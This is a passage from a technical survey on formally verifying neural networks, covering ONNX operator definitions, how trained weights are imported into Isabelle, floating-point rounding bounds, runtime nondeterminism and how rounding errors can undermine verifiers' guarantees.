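0.5v (1 + erf(v/√2))

where erf is the error function. Many programs use an approximation instead:

0.5v (1 + tanh(√(2/π)(v + 0.044715v³)))

Isabelle has only the approximation of GELU, while Keras uses the exact formula by default. Brucker and Stell list the exact version as having no counterpart in Isabelle, but note that another entry in Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs defines the error function needed to add it.

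At v = 1, the exact value is 0.84134 and the approximate value is 0.84119. The difference is largest near v = ±2.7, at about 0.0005, so a single neuron passes a test with a tolerance of 0.001. But a neuron in the next layer that adds 100 such values with weights of 1 could be off by almost 0.05. A user can include this difference in the error bound, as with rounding, or remove it by defining the exact function.

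### How ONNX attaches a version to an operator's meaning

To handle changing definitions, ONNX uses versioned operator sets, or opsets, each a numbered snapshot of the available operators and their meanings. The ONNX specification requires every model to name the opsets it relies on, and a runtime must support all the operators in them or reject the model. Once ONNX has declared an operator stable, later opsets must not change its meaning.

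ONNX revises an operator by publishing a new definition under the old name with a new version number. For example, *Softmax - 11 vs 13*, a line-by-line comparison, shows that version 11 of Softmax flattens its input into a two-dimensional table and then normalises each row, while version 13 normalises along a single axis of the original array. With the default settings, both versions give the same result for a plain list of class scores per image. For a 1 × 2 × 2 array of zeros, however, version 11 returns four values of 0.25 and version 13 returns four values of 0.5.

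The file is unambiguous as long as the software reading it takes the opset number into account, but some software doesn't. The change *Correct behavior of Softmax < opset 13* fixed this error in the part of ONNX Runtime that uses WebNN, a browser interface for neural networks.

ONNX can also represent both hard sigmoids because its HardSigmoid operator has an explicit slope. The slope is 0.2 by default, and an exporter can set it to 1/6 for a Keras 3 model. Files exported from the two Keras versions then have different slope values.

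Verifiers usually support only some of ONNX's operators. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) describes a platform whose internal language supports a subset of opset 13. At the time, ONNX defined 193 operators. In VNN-LIB 2.0, Roy and colleagues tie the meaning of a query to the opset of the accompanying model. A solver should read the opset number from the model file and report an error if two networks in one query use different opsets. They add that people sometimes don't record the ONNX version of a verification task, although the result depends on it.

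### What the operator definitions leave open

A version number helps only if the definition it refers to is complete. The one-sentence summary of convolution that Cordeiro and colleagues criticised is identical in versions 1, 11 and 22. The operator's page specifies the array shapes, the step size and the padding, but it has no formula for the output. It therefore leaves unclear whether the filter is reversed before multiplication, as in the mathematical definition of convolution, or used unreversed, as in deep-learning frameworks.

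The examples on the page don't settle the question either, because a faulty importer could reproduce all of them and still get both points wrong. Every filter in them consists entirely of 1s, so reversing it changes nothing. The SAME_LOWER example pads each axis with an even number of zeros, so SAME_UPPER would give the same result.

The wording has also changed between versions. In version 1, the two SAME settings pad the input so that the output size matches the input size. From version 11 on, the output size is the input size divided by the step size, rounded up. For an input of length 4 and a step of 2, the output length is 4 if version 1 is read literally and 2 if version 11 is.

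Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels at which someone can describe a network:

- SL0: formulas on real numbers or integers.
- SL1: the number formats, and what happens when a result is out of range.
- SL2: the order of all elementary operations, and the approximations used for functions such as e^x.
- SL3: the mapping onto hardware, including the rounding rule. Two implementations that match at this level produce identical bits.

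They place ONNX only "more or less" at SL0 because some operator definitions lack critical details. ONNX falls short of SL1 because it records number formats without defining what happens outside their range. For example, 8-bit integers run from −128 to 127, and ONNX doesn't define the result of 127 + 1. A formal model on real numbers needs only SL0, so the missing operator details matter more for it than the undefined out-of-range behavior.

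The team had to modify the ONNX files exported from Keras for its helicopter networks before the files worked with the C code generators, which supported only some operators and settings. None of the generators supported the LSTM operator, a layer with memory that the weight estimator uses, so the team rebuilt that network by hand in SCADE, a tool for safety-critical software. Each such rewrite has to preserve the network's definition, and a person or a test has to confirm that it did.

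### Towards a formal ONNX specification

ONNX still has no formal semantics. Roy and colleagues report that a working group formed in 2024 to develop one for a subset of the format, the Safety-Related Profile, and that as of 2026 it has announced no release date. The group is now called SONNX, for Safe ONNX. Critical Software's *Dependable AI* lists Airbus, Thales, ONERA and the French research organisation CEA among its participants. Certification is a main motive. The draft aviation standard ED-324, as Valot and colleagues interpret it, requires an unambiguous definition of every operator and of how the operators combine. In *SONNX*, a 2026 conference talk, Jenn presented the group's first results and said it aims to meet such requirements without departing from the ONNX standard.

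The most concrete result so far is the set of verified operators in SONNX's *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, which contains the files for a paper accepted at the 2026 SAIV symposium. It describes each operator in words, formulas and examples, then gives two formal versions in Why3, a program-verification tool. The first defines the operator mathematically, and the second is an implementation that can be turned into C code. The developers prove that the implementation satisfies the mathematical definition. This would fill the gap in the convolution page, because a formal definition must specify whether the filter is reversed.

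The collection covers a limited set of operators, and its example network is a logistic regression, a single weighted sum followed by a sigmoid. A second paper, also from 2026, defines how a whole graph of operators executes. Critical Software proposes using the verified code as a trusted reference for testing faster implementations. An importer's author could also use it to check each operator imported from an ONNX file. The Isabelle importer reads TensorFlow.js files, whose operators have no such reference, so only TensorFlow's computation defines them.

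## How do the weights reach the formal model, and what can be lost on the way?

A formal model with the wrong numbers computes the wrong function, even if every operator is defined correctly. The NOR network has only three numbers, so each one is easy to follow from the saved file into Isabelle.

### From bytes to numbers

Besides the layer structure, the JSON file of a TensorFlow.js model contains what TensorFlow calls a manifest of the binary weight files. For the NOR network, the manifest has two entries:

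| Name | Shape | Type |
|---|---|---|
| dense/kernel | [2, 1] | float32 |
| dense/bias | [1] | float32 |

The first entry is the weight matrix, under Keras's name for it. Its shape gives the number of inputs, then the number of outputs. The binary file has no labels or separators, so a reader needs the manifest to tell that the first two numbers are weights and the third is the bias. The compass network has four entries, which take up 108, 12, 48 and 16 bytes.

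For large models, the converter splits the binary data into several files, called shards. The default shard size is 4 MB, enough for 1,048,576 float32 numbers, according to Socket's *Getting started*, a copy of the converter's documentation. A program reading the weights has to join the shards in the right order before decoding them.

The numbers are little-endian, which means that the least significant byte comes first. Encoding the three documented numbers in this way gives the file's 12 bytes, here in hexadecimal:

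| Bytes in the file | Reversed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| AA 6B 97 C0 | C0976BAA | −9,923,498 × 2^−21 |
| C7 8A 93 C0 | C0938AC7 | −9,669,319 × 2^−21 |
| 72 84 11 40 | 40118472 | 9,536,626 × 2^−22 |

To decode the first number, write C0976BAA in binary and split it into the three fields of a float32:

1 | 10000001 | 00101110110101110101010

The sign bit is 1, so the number is negative. The exponent field is 129, and subtracting the format's fixed offset of 127 gives 2. The last field is 1,534,890, and the implied leading 1 adds 2^23, for a total of 9,923,498. The value is therefore −9,923,498 × 2^(2−23), or −4.73189258575439453125 exactly.

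### What a shape check catches

A reader that makes a mistake in any of these steps still gets three numbers. The table shows the effect on the NOR network, with a cut-off at zero and the answers in the order (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1):

| Mistake | First weight | Second weight | Bias | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −4.73 | −4.61 | 2.27 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| wrong byte order | −2.1 × 10^−13 | −70,951.5 | 5.2 × 10^30 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
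| bias read first | −4.61 | 2.27 | −4.73 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| weights swapped | −4.61 | −4.73 | 2.27 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |

A shape check catches none of these mistakes, because the weight matrix still has two entries and the bias still has one. The wrong byte order is easy to spot, since trained weights rarely differ by 43 orders of magnitude. Reading the bias first produces plausible numbers and changes only one of the four answers. Swapping the weights changes no answers and is detectable only by comparing the weighted sums for (0, 1) or (1, 0), which change by 0.12.

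A shape check catches a transposed weight matrix unless the matrix is square, because transposing a square matrix doesn't change its shape. Transposing the NOR network's matrix, for example, would give a layer with one input and two outputs, which contradicts the layer description elsewhere in the JSON file.

This matters because tools orient the weight matrix differently. Aleksandrov and Völlinger (2023), in *Formalizing Piecewise Affine Activation Functions of Neural Networks in Coq*, define a dense layer in the proof assistant Coq as Mx + b, with one row of M for each output. Keras uses one row for each input, so a converter from Keras to this model would have to transpose every matrix. Their example layer has the matrix rows (2.7, 0) and (1, 0.01) and the biases 1 and 0.25. For the input (1, 0) it gives 3.7 and 1.25, while the transposed matrix gives 3.7 and 0.25. Like TorchLean, their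 Coq model makes shapes part of the types, but a 2 × 2 matrix has the same shape when transposed, so the type check accepts both versions.

A reader can also use the right shape but fill it column by column instead of row by row. In the compass network, the second number in the file is the weight from the first input to the second neuron, but a column-wise reader would use it as the weight from the second input to the first neuron. A shape check can't detect this error, whether or not the matrix is square. A test on the NOR network can't detect it either, because its matrix has only one column.

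Brucker and Stell designed the importer so that one decoder serves several formal models, including the graph-based and layer-based ones. This saves work, but an error in the decoder would affect all of them. A proof that two of these models are equivalent would still succeed, since both would contain the same wrong numbers.

### Decimal weights are close to the stored ones but not equal

Every finite float32 number is an integer times a power of two, as in the decoding above. Isabelle's real numbers include all of these, so an importer could transfer each weight exactly. The Isabelle importer instead goes through decimal notation. The first weight in the imported compass network is

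6684626/10000000 = 3342313/5000000

In lowest terms, the weight's denominator is 2^6 × 5^7. A float32 number's denominator in lowest terms is always a power of two, so this weight is not a float32 number. The nearest float32 number is 11214941/2^24, about 2.6 × 10^−8 away. By the same argument, none of the compass network's 46 imported numbers is a float32 number.

The decimals still identify the stored numbers. Nine significant digits are always enough to identify a float32 number, because 10^8 is larger than 2^24, but eight can be too few. For example, between 1000 and 1024, eight-digit decimals are 0.0001 apart and float32 numbers are only about 0.00006 apart, so two float32 numbers can share a decimal. Gierth, in *Change floating-point output format for improved performance*, describes the same requirement in PostgreSQL. The database used to print 32-bit numbers with six digits by default,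 and programs that had to preserve them exactly raised this to nine.

Many float32 numbers can be recovered from fewer than nine digits. The seven-digit decimal closest to the stored compass weight is 0.6684626, and no other float32 number is closer to that decimal than the stored weight. A program that reads 0.6684626 into a float32 variable therefore recovers the original bits. Isabelle uses exactly 0.6684626 without rounding it to float32, so the weight in the formal model differs slightly from the stored one.

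### Where the importer rounds

The importer turns bytes into a 32-bit number, the number into decimal digits, and the digits into a fraction in Isabelle. The last step is exact because the code in the Archive of Formal Proofs' *File ‹Nano_JSON_Type.ML›* builds an integer from the digits and divides it by a power of ten. The code stops with an error if the number is infinite or NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation such as 0/0), so a network whose training produced such values does not become a formal model.

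The compass file shows that the digits are lost before this step. It contains the second layer's weights twice, because the developers built that layer with preset starting values, which the JSON text records. One weight is 0.04108836501836777 in the text, and the corresponding weight from the binary file is 0.041088365. Both become fractions in the same Isabelle definition, but only the one from the binary file has lost digits, so the rounding must happen when the importer converts a decoded 32-bit number to decimal digits.

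The documentation's NOR example has longer decimals, such as the 17-digit −4.7318925857543945. A 64-bit number needs at most 17 digits, so the example probably comes from a version of the importer that widened each float32 number to 64 bits before printing it. These decimals aren't exact either. The first weight's exact value has 21 digits and differs from the printed one by about 3 × 10^−17.

### A software update that changed the formal model

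In November 2025 Lawrence Paulson, one of Isabelle's creators, reported that the neural network formalisation no longer worked with the development version of Isabelle. A proof had failed that compared the imported network with a written-out copy of it, which should have been identical. As Brucker (2025) explained in *AFP entry Neural_Networks*, the cause was a change in how Poly/ML, the compiler that Isabelle runs on, displayed 32-bit numbers. For the bytes C5 10 E8 3B, which encode the compass network's first bias, the two versions gave:

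| Version | Decimal | Distance from the stored number |
|---|---|---|
| Isabelle2025 | 0.007082077209 | 9 × 10^−14 |
| Isabelle2025-1 | 0.007082077 | 2.1 × 10^−10 |

Peter Lammich, another Isabelle developer, checked that both decimals have the same nearest float32 number. In the same email thread, Makarius (2025) noted that Isabelle had moved from Poly/ML 5.9.1 to 5.9.2. David Matthews, who develops Poly/ML, called the new way of converting floating-point numbers to digits probably the biggest change in that release. The new conversion uses the Ryu algorithm, which looks for the shortest decimal that identifies the number.

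So the formal model changed although nobody had edited the saved network. The difference is tiny, but a theorem about the old function may not hold for the new one, so Isabelle has to check the proofs again. Brucker considered the new digits acceptable and updated the written-out copy to match. He also pointed out that the failed proof had given early warning of the change, as intended.

Paulson asked how anyone could know that the digits wouldn't change again. Exact transfer would settle this, because an importer that computed the integer and the power of two directly from the bits, as in the NOR example, would give a result that doesn't depend on how any program prints numbers.

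### How much do the weight errors matter?

A shortest decimal lies within half a float32 spacing of the stored number, so its relative error is at most u = 2^−24, or about 6 × 10^−8 (apart from numbers extremely close to zero). For one neuron with weights w_j, bias b and inputs x_j, the weighted sum then changes by at most

u (|b| + Σ_j |w_j| |x_j|)

For the NOR network on the input (1, 1), the bound on the change in the sum is 6.9 × 10^−7. Replacing its three numbers with their shortest decimals, −4.7318926, −4.6106906 and 2.2737088, changes the sum by 4.1 × 10^−8. The runtime's rounding error on that input was about twelve times as large as this change.

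In a network with several layers, later weights can enlarge an error from an earlier layer. Suppose every activation function is ReLU or the identity, neither of which enlarges a difference. Replace every weight, bias and input with its absolute value, and let M be the largest output of the resulting network. For L layers, every output of the original network changes by at most

((1 + u)^L − 1) M ≈ L u M

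The compass network has two layers, and M is at most 22.9 if all inputs are between −1 and 1. The outputs can therefore change by at most 2.8 × 10^−6. By the margin rule, decimal weights can't change the predicted class on any input with a margin above 5.6 × 10^−6.

The bound becomes useless for larger networks. If a network has four layers without biases, and the absolute values of each neuron's weights add up to 50, M can reach 50^4 = 6,250,000 and the bound is about 1.5. The true error is probably far smaller because positive and negative errors partly cancel, which the bound doesn't account for. For such a network, transferring the weights exactly is simpler than improving the error analysis.

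### Quantised weights

Some developers shrink a model by quantising it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. The TensorFlow.js converter offers this as an option, as Socket documents. With 8-bit quantisation, the file contains a whole number from 0 to 255 for each weight, and the manifest adds a scale and a minimum for the group. The reader recovers each weight as

number × scale + minimum

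The errors are much larger than those from decimal notation. The compass network's first-layer weights range from −1.39 to 1.73, so 256 evenly spaced values would be about 0.012 apart, and rounding could move a weight by up to about 0.006. That is more than 200,000 times the error in the weight 0.6684626.

Quantisation creates no mismatch if the importer and the runtime both read the quantised file. But a theorem about the network before quantisation doesn't cover the quantised network without a separate bound on the difference between the two. The importer also has to apply the scale and minimum. If it read the data as float32 without them, a length check would catch the error, because the data would be only a quarter of the expected length.

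### What other importers guarantee

Aleksandrov and Völlinger compare three ways of bringing a trained network into a proof assistant. An earlier Coq project by Bagnall and Stewart used a Python script to convert PyTorch networks, with no guarantee that the result was correct. The Isabelle importer has no general guarantee either, so users have to establish correctness separately for each network.

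The third is a converter from ONNX to Coq that Aleksandrov and Völlinger were working with. Most of it is written in Coq, and its core has a correctness proof. Such a proof covers every network the converter accepts, which checking individual networks can't do. But the parts outside the core still have to be trusted. The proof also depends on a definition of what an ONNX file means, and since ONNX has no formal semantics, the converter's developers have to supply their own.

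Their Coq model includes an "unknown" layer type for operators it doesn't cover, and evaluating a network that contains one fails. A converter can use this type for an operator it doesn't recognise, instead of guessing a definition or leaving the layer out.

Bagnall and Stewart's model uses custom floating-point numbers, while Aleksandrov and Völlinger chose real numbers so they could use Coq's calculus library. A model on real numbers can hold float32 weights exactly, but only if the converter doesn't round them when writing them as decimals.

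Automatic verifiers mostly read ONNX files, which normally store weights in binary, so a parser can load them without converting them to or from decimal. It can still get the layout wrong. For example, Gemm, the ONNX operator for dense layers, has a transB setting that specifies whether to transpose the weight matrix. A parser that ignored this setting would produce the wrong network, and if the matrix were square, the shapes would still match.

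Marabou has its own ONNX parser, and α,β-CROWN first converts the file into a PyTorch network. Neither comes with a proof that it reads the file correctly. VNN-COMP's organisers indirectly test this step when they run a counterexample in ONNX Runtime, because a counterexample for a misread network will often fail on the real one. There is no counterexample to run when a verifier reports a property as proved, so this test doesn't cover those results.

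### How often do converters produce a wrong network?

*Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) was the first study of failures in model converters, and it covers the programs that turn PyTorch and TensorFlow networks into ONNX files. The researchers classified 200 reported problems by symptom, cause and location. They also converted 8,797 networks, some from real projects and some generated for the test.

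Crashes were among the most common symptoms, but they are relatively harmless here because they leave no network to verify. The other common symptom was a converted network that gave wrong outputs on some inputs. This accounted for 33% of the reported problems, which may be an underestimate because users have to notice a wrong output before they can report it. In the conversion experiment, 8% of the networks behaved incorrectly, but that figure includes artificial networks, so it isn't an estimate for typical ones. PyTorch has since rewritten its ONNX exporter, and current rates could be quite different.

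About 75% of the defects were in node conversion, the stage that replaces each of the framework's operators with ONNX operators. A byte-by-byte comparison of the weights would miss most such defects, because the operators can be wrong even when every weight is correct.

The researchers could not trace the wrong outputs to particular operators. The errors may be associated with certain sequences of operators, which suggests that testing each operator separately isn't enough. They conclude that engineers can rely on ONNX converters but should compare the converted network's behaviour with the original's.

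## How far can rounding move the framework's answer?

The remaining cause of disagreement is rounding in the runtime. A standard bound from numerical analysis on the resulting error depends on the sizes of the weights and inputs and on the number of terms in each sum.

### The bound for one weighted sum

A float32 operation returns the float32 number nearest to the exact result. Unless the result overflows or is extremely close to zero, the returned number equals the exact result times 1 + δ, where |δ| is at most u = 2^−24, about 6 × 10^−8.

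The sum w₁x₁ + … + w_n x_n takes n multiplications and n − 1 additions. Each product picks up one rounding error from its multiplication and one from every addition it passes through, so at most n in total. The runtime's result is therefore the exact sum of slightly altered products, each multiplied by a factor between (1 − u)^n and (1 + u)^n. Because (1 − u)^n ≥ 1 − nu and (1 + u)^n ≤ 1/(1 − u)^n, the factor differs from 1 by at most

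γ_n = nu/(1 − nu)

as long as nu is below 1. The error in the whole sum is then at most

γ_n (|w₁x₁| + … + |w_n x_n|)

A bias adds one term and one addition, so n becomes n + 1. The error bound holds for any order of additions, because no product goes through more than n − 1 of them.

For the NOR network on the input (1, 1), the absolute values of the two weights and the bias add up to 11.6, so the bound on the rounding error is 3u × 11.6, or 2.1 × 10^−6. The actual error was 4.8 × 10^−7 when the terms were added in the usual order.

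### Through an activation and a second layer

ReLU and the identity add no rounding error and never enlarge a difference. A sigmoid shrinks an incoming error to at most a quarter of its size, because its slope is never above 1/4, but computing it adds rounding error. That added error depends on how the library computes e^v, and the IEEE standard doesn't require library functions to return the nearest float32 number.

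The second layer receives values that are already wrong by up to ε₁. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Spec2Weights*, give the bound for its outputs in a ReLU network as

ε₂ = |W₂| ε₁ + γ_n (|W₂| (|h₁| + ε₁) + |b₂|)

where h₁ is the exact output of the first layer, n is the number of inputs to the second layer plus one, and the bars replace every number with its absolute value. The first term is the inherited error and the rest is new rounding error.

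Take a network with 9 inputs, 3 hidden units and 4 outputs, and suppose that all inputs, weights and biases lie between −1 and 1. Leaving out terms of size u², the bounds are:

| | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Terms per sum, with bias | 10 | 4 |
| Largest sum of absolute values | 10 | 3 × 10 + 1 = 31 |
| Inherited error | 0 | 3 × 100u = 300u |
| New rounding error | 10u × 10 = 100u | 4u × 31 = 124u |
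| Total | 100u ≈ 6.0 × 10^−6 | 424u ≈ 2.5 × 10^−5 |

The compass network has this shape. Some of its weights are larger than 1, but M, the largest output after replacing every number with its absolute value, is at most 22.9 for inputs between −1 and 1. The rounding error over both layers is at most about (10 + 4)uM = 1.9 × 10^−5, seven times the bound for the importer's decimal weights. The two bounds add up to 2.2 × 10^−5, so by the margin rule the runtime and the formal model choose the same class on any input with a margin above 4.4 × 10^−5.

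### When float32 doesn't round at all

Some networks have no rounding error. Suppose every term of a weighted sum is a whole number times the same fixed power of two. If the absolute values of these whole numbers add up to at most 2^24, float32 can represent every partial sum exactly, so the result is exact regardless of the order in which the terms are added.

In units of 2^−22, the NOR network's bias is 9,536,626. This is below 2^24 (16,777,216), so the sum for (0, 0) is exact. For (1, 1) the total is 48,722,260, which exceeds 2^24, so the rule does not apply, and adding the terms in the usual order does cause rounding.

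Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied 15 networks whose weights a language model wrote directly, without training. Most of these weights are small whole numbers or short binary fractions. The rule covers 11 of the networks on stated sets of inputs, so proofs about their exact versions also hold for the float32 versions on those inputs. A twelfth, which reads Roman numerals, has weights such as 0.01 that float32 cannot represent exactly, but its margin is 57 times the error bound. Trained weights usually use all 24 binary digits, so the rule will rarely apply to them.

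### Why the bound becomes useless in deep networks

In the worst case, each layer multiplies the error it inherits by the absolute values of its weights. *LAMP* (2026), which concerns language models that run in mixed precision, notes that such worst-case bounds grow exponentially with depth. In the earlier example, the network has four layers and each neuron's absolute weights add up to 50. If each neuron also has 1,000 inputs, the bound on the rounding error is about 4 × 1,000 × u × 50^4, or 1,500. This is too large to be useful, because the outputs are typically between −20 and 20.

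Like the earlier bound for decimal weights, this one ignores cancellation between positive and negative errors. *TAO* (2025), a scheme for checking neural network computations across devices, calls carrying bounds through deep models impractical. It instead bounds each operator separately and also uses thresholds measured on representative inputs. These thresholds are much closer to the real errors, but the error on an unusual input could exceed them.

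*Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference* (El Arar, Filip and colleagues, 2025) tracks the relative error of each neuron instead of one worst case per layer. It uses condition numbers, which measure how strongly a calculation magnifies relative errors. The condition number of a weighted sum is the sum of its terms' absolute values divided by the absolute value of the result. In the NOR network on (0, 1), it is 6.88/2.34, or about 2.9. A neuron whose terms nearly cancel has a much larger condition number, so a developer can use higher precision for that neuron and lower precision elsewhere.

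*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) bounds the rounding error for every input within a given distance of a test input. At each layer, it multiplies the error from earlier layers mainly by the layer's spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector. The spectral norm accounts for weights with opposite signs, which a bound based on the weights' absolute values ignores.

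Murray also tightens the bound by running the same weights in float64, whose unit roundoff is 2^−53, about 500 million times smaller than u. For the compass network, the two-layer bound in float64 is about 4 × 10^−14, so the difference between the float32 and float64 outputs on the same input is almost exactly the float32 rounding error. Anyone testing a small network can do the same. The comparison measures the error only at the inputs tested, so Murray still needs a computed bound for the inputs around them.

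The table gives the percentage of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which Murray's certifier also guarantees the same class for all inputs within the chosen distance:

| Network | Ignoring rounding | Float32, computed bound | Float32, with float64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
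| HIGGS-1024 (particle physics) | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

These networks have five to twelve hidden layers, so useful float32 bounds are possible well beyond toy examples. The CIFAR-10 network loses the most, which Murray attributes to the task rather than the network's size, since a character-recognition network with the same architecture loses less than one percentage point. In 16-bit arithmetic, the method certifies nothing on any of the networks.

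### Why the same weights give different outputs

The order of additions is a common cause of rounding differences. A GPU routine splits a long sum among threads in a way that depends on the size of its input. *LLM-42* (2026) describes the effect on services that run language models. These services process requests in batches, so the order of additions for one request can depend on how many others arrive with it. CPUs can have the same problem. According to Intel's *Numerical Reproducibility*, its matrix routines may return slightly different results from run to run on the same inputs.

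Many processors can also multiply and add in one step, called a fused multiply-add, which rounds once instead of twice. For example, if x = 1 + 2^−23, the exact value of x² − (1 + 2^−22) is 2^−46. A fused multiply-add returns this value, but with separate steps x² rounds to 1 + 2^−22 and the answer is 0.

The bound γ_n covers the order of additions and fused multiply-adds, but not matrix units that reduce the precision of their inputs. NVIDIA's graphics processors from the Ampere generation onwards have a mode called TensorFloat-32, which keeps only 10 of the 23 stored binary digits of each input. TensorFlow turns this mode on by default, even for a network whose weights and outputs are all float32, according to the documentation for *tf.config.experimental.enable_tensor_float_32_execution*. The example there adds up 1,024 products of 1.0001 and 1. With 10 digits, 1.0001 becomes 1, so the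 result is 1024.0 instead of about 1024.1. The worst-case float32 bound for this sum is 0.0625, so float32 arithmetic could not produce an error of 0.1 in any order of addition.

TensorFlow uses the mode only for arrays of certain shapes. If it applied to the NOR network, the two weights would become −4.73046875 and −4.609375, and the sum for (1, 1) would change by 0.0027. That is more than 5,000 times the ordinary rounding error but still far too small to change the answer. On Google's TPU chips, TensorFlow by default performs some float32 operations in bfloat16, which stores only seven fraction bits.

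Compiling the graph can change the result too. *Explanation of Automatic Fusion Module Precision Consistency*, part of the documentation for a Huawei graph compiler, lists four reasons why fused and separate operators give different results: intermediate values kept at higher precision, different processor instructions, a different order of additions, and different approximations of functions such as the reciprocal square root. The compiler's developers consider these differences unavoidable in principle. Only operators that move data without calculating, such as those that reshape an array, can be expected to match bit for bit.

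Moving from a CPU to a GPU can combine several of these changes. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* warns that the two can give different results even for bitwise identical inputs, and that results can also differ between PyTorch releases. In TensorFlow, Intel's oneDNN library can change the result on the same CPU because it uses a different order of operations. Setting TF_ENABLE_ONEDNN_OPTS=0 turns oneDNN off, according to a reply to Yusuf_Baydogan on Google's developer forum.

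### What TensorFlow promises

TensorFlow's compatibility guide excludes floating-point details from its guarantees. The values an operator computes "may change at any time", and users should rely on approximate accuracy, not specific bits. A test that requires identical bits could therefore fail after a routine update, even if the saved file and the formal model haven't changed.

According to TensorFlow's *tf.config.experimental.enable_op_determinism*, a separate setting makes operators return exactly the same outputs for the same inputs on the same hardware. The setting is off by default and usually makes programs slower. Some operators have no deterministic version and stop with an error. The guarantee also requires the same software environment and doesn't extend to other versions of TensorFlow. NVIDIA's *Deterministic Training and Reproducibility* describes similar limits for one of the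 company's toolkits, where changing the GPU model, library version or number of GPUs can alter results.

Determinism makes the rounding error repeatable but not smaller. The runtime returns the same output for the same input every time, but that output may still be anywhere within the error bound.

### Measurements on large language models

In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in 12 configurations, combining two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The models always output the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), so with exact arithmetic each model would have produced the same text in every configuration.

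For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2024, the standard deviation of accuracy across configurations was 9.15 percentage points in bfloat16, 5.74 in FP16 and 0 in float32. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 9 points is about three problems. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the standard deviations were 1.04, 1.12 and 0.12 points in the same three formats, so float32 doesn't remove the variation completely.

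One of their examples shows how a small error changes the text. In one configuration, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The two words' scores before softmax therefore differed by 0.125 in the first configuration and 0.0002 in the second. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so changing one score by a single step may have been enough. After the first different token, the two runs receive different inputs, and the rest of their answers can differ completely.

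Yuan and colleagues suggest storing the weights in 16 bits but doing all calculations in float32. This keeps most of the memory savings but loses the speed of 16-bit arithmetic. Rounding errors are easier to contain in a classifier that makes one decision per input, because an error on one image doesn't affect the result for the next.

### How rounding broke verified guarantees

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding errors could invalidate a verifier's results. They used MIPVerify, a verifier meant to decide every case exactly, on digit and photograph classifiers trained to resist small input changes. They adjusted an image's brightness until it only just passed verification, then searched for a nearby image that the PyTorch network classified differently. They found such images for PyTorch convolution routines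 on CPUs and GPUs. The five routines they studied had different rounding errors, so each needed its own search.

These inputs are rare among ordinary images. Murray ran a similar search against a formally verified certifier that calculates in exact fractions. For three normally trained float32 networks, the search found false guarantees only for image changes with a total size of about 4 × 10^−8 to 2 × 10^−6. At the sizes users care about, between 0.141 and 0.3, a search over the networks' test images found none.

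The risk is much greater when an attacker controls the weights. Murray altered the digit classifier so that its rounding errors grew about a million times larger, but its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The exact certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images as safe, and for 24 of them Murray found a nearby image that the classifier assigned to a different class. For the altered photograph classifier, the search found counterexamples to 7.9% of the guarantees. Murray's own certifier, which calculates a bound on rounding error from the weights, rejected all of these cases.

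### A correct bound on the wrong network

A verifier can account correctly for its own rounding and still compute bounds that exclude the deployed network's output. Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output of the real-valued network f, and practically sound if its bounds contain every output that the runtime r can return.

Many verifiers use interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. After every step, the verifier rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up. Adding 2^24, 1 and 1 in float32 shows why this may not be enough:

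| Order | Runtime's result | Verifier's interval |
|---|---|---|
| (1 + 1) + 2^24 | 2^24 + 2 | only 2^24 + 2 |
| (2^24 + 1) + 1 | 2^24 | 2^24 to 2^24 + 4 |

The top interval is exact for f, since the exact sum is 2^24 + 2. But if the verifier adds in that order and the runtime adds in the other, the runtime's result is outside the interval.

Szász and colleagues prove the following about interval arithmetic for sums of fixed numbers:

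- The interval contains the exact sum, whatever order the verifier uses.
- If the verifier uses an order that gives the runtime's smallest possible result, its lower bound holds for the runtime too. The same is true of the largest result and the upper bound.
- If the runtime may use any order, some inputs and some verifier orders give an interval that misses a possible result.
- Adding the numbers in decreasing order, or in decreasing order of absolute value, doesn't always give the smallest result, so neither is a safe general choice.

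The first three results also hold for zonotopes, which track how values depend on one another, when they use the rounding method of the verifier RefineZono. Methods based on linear bounds, such as DeepPoly and CROWN, reduce to interval arithmetic on these sums. Szász and colleagues suspect, but don't prove, that finding the order of addition with the smallest or largest result is NP-hard.

Practical soundness is still possible despite these results. The bound γ_n holds for every order, and in the example it allows an error of just over 2, enough to cover both results. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' bound covers all orders for the same reason. The rounding model that Murray uses does too, although Murray's machine-checked proof fixes one order. Such bounds still require every operation to be at least as accurate as float32, and a runtime using TensorFloat-32 doesn't meet that requirement.

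### Which verifiers failed

To test real tools, Szász and colleagues used the digit classifier whose accuracy depended on the batch size, which is the easiest case for a verifier. Two more react to the order of additions in ways that are harder to detect, and others react to a change between 32-bit and 64-bit precision. They ran eight verifiers on the first 100 test images and counted a success only if the tool refused to declare any of them safe:

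| Verifiers | Precision | Order, easy | Order, medium | Order, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | missed | found | missed | missed |
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | missed | found | found | missed |

β-CROWN gave the same results in 32-bit and 64-bit versions on a CPU, and in 64 bits on a GPU. Szász and colleagues attribute the successes in the medium case to luck, because nothing in the methods guarantees them.

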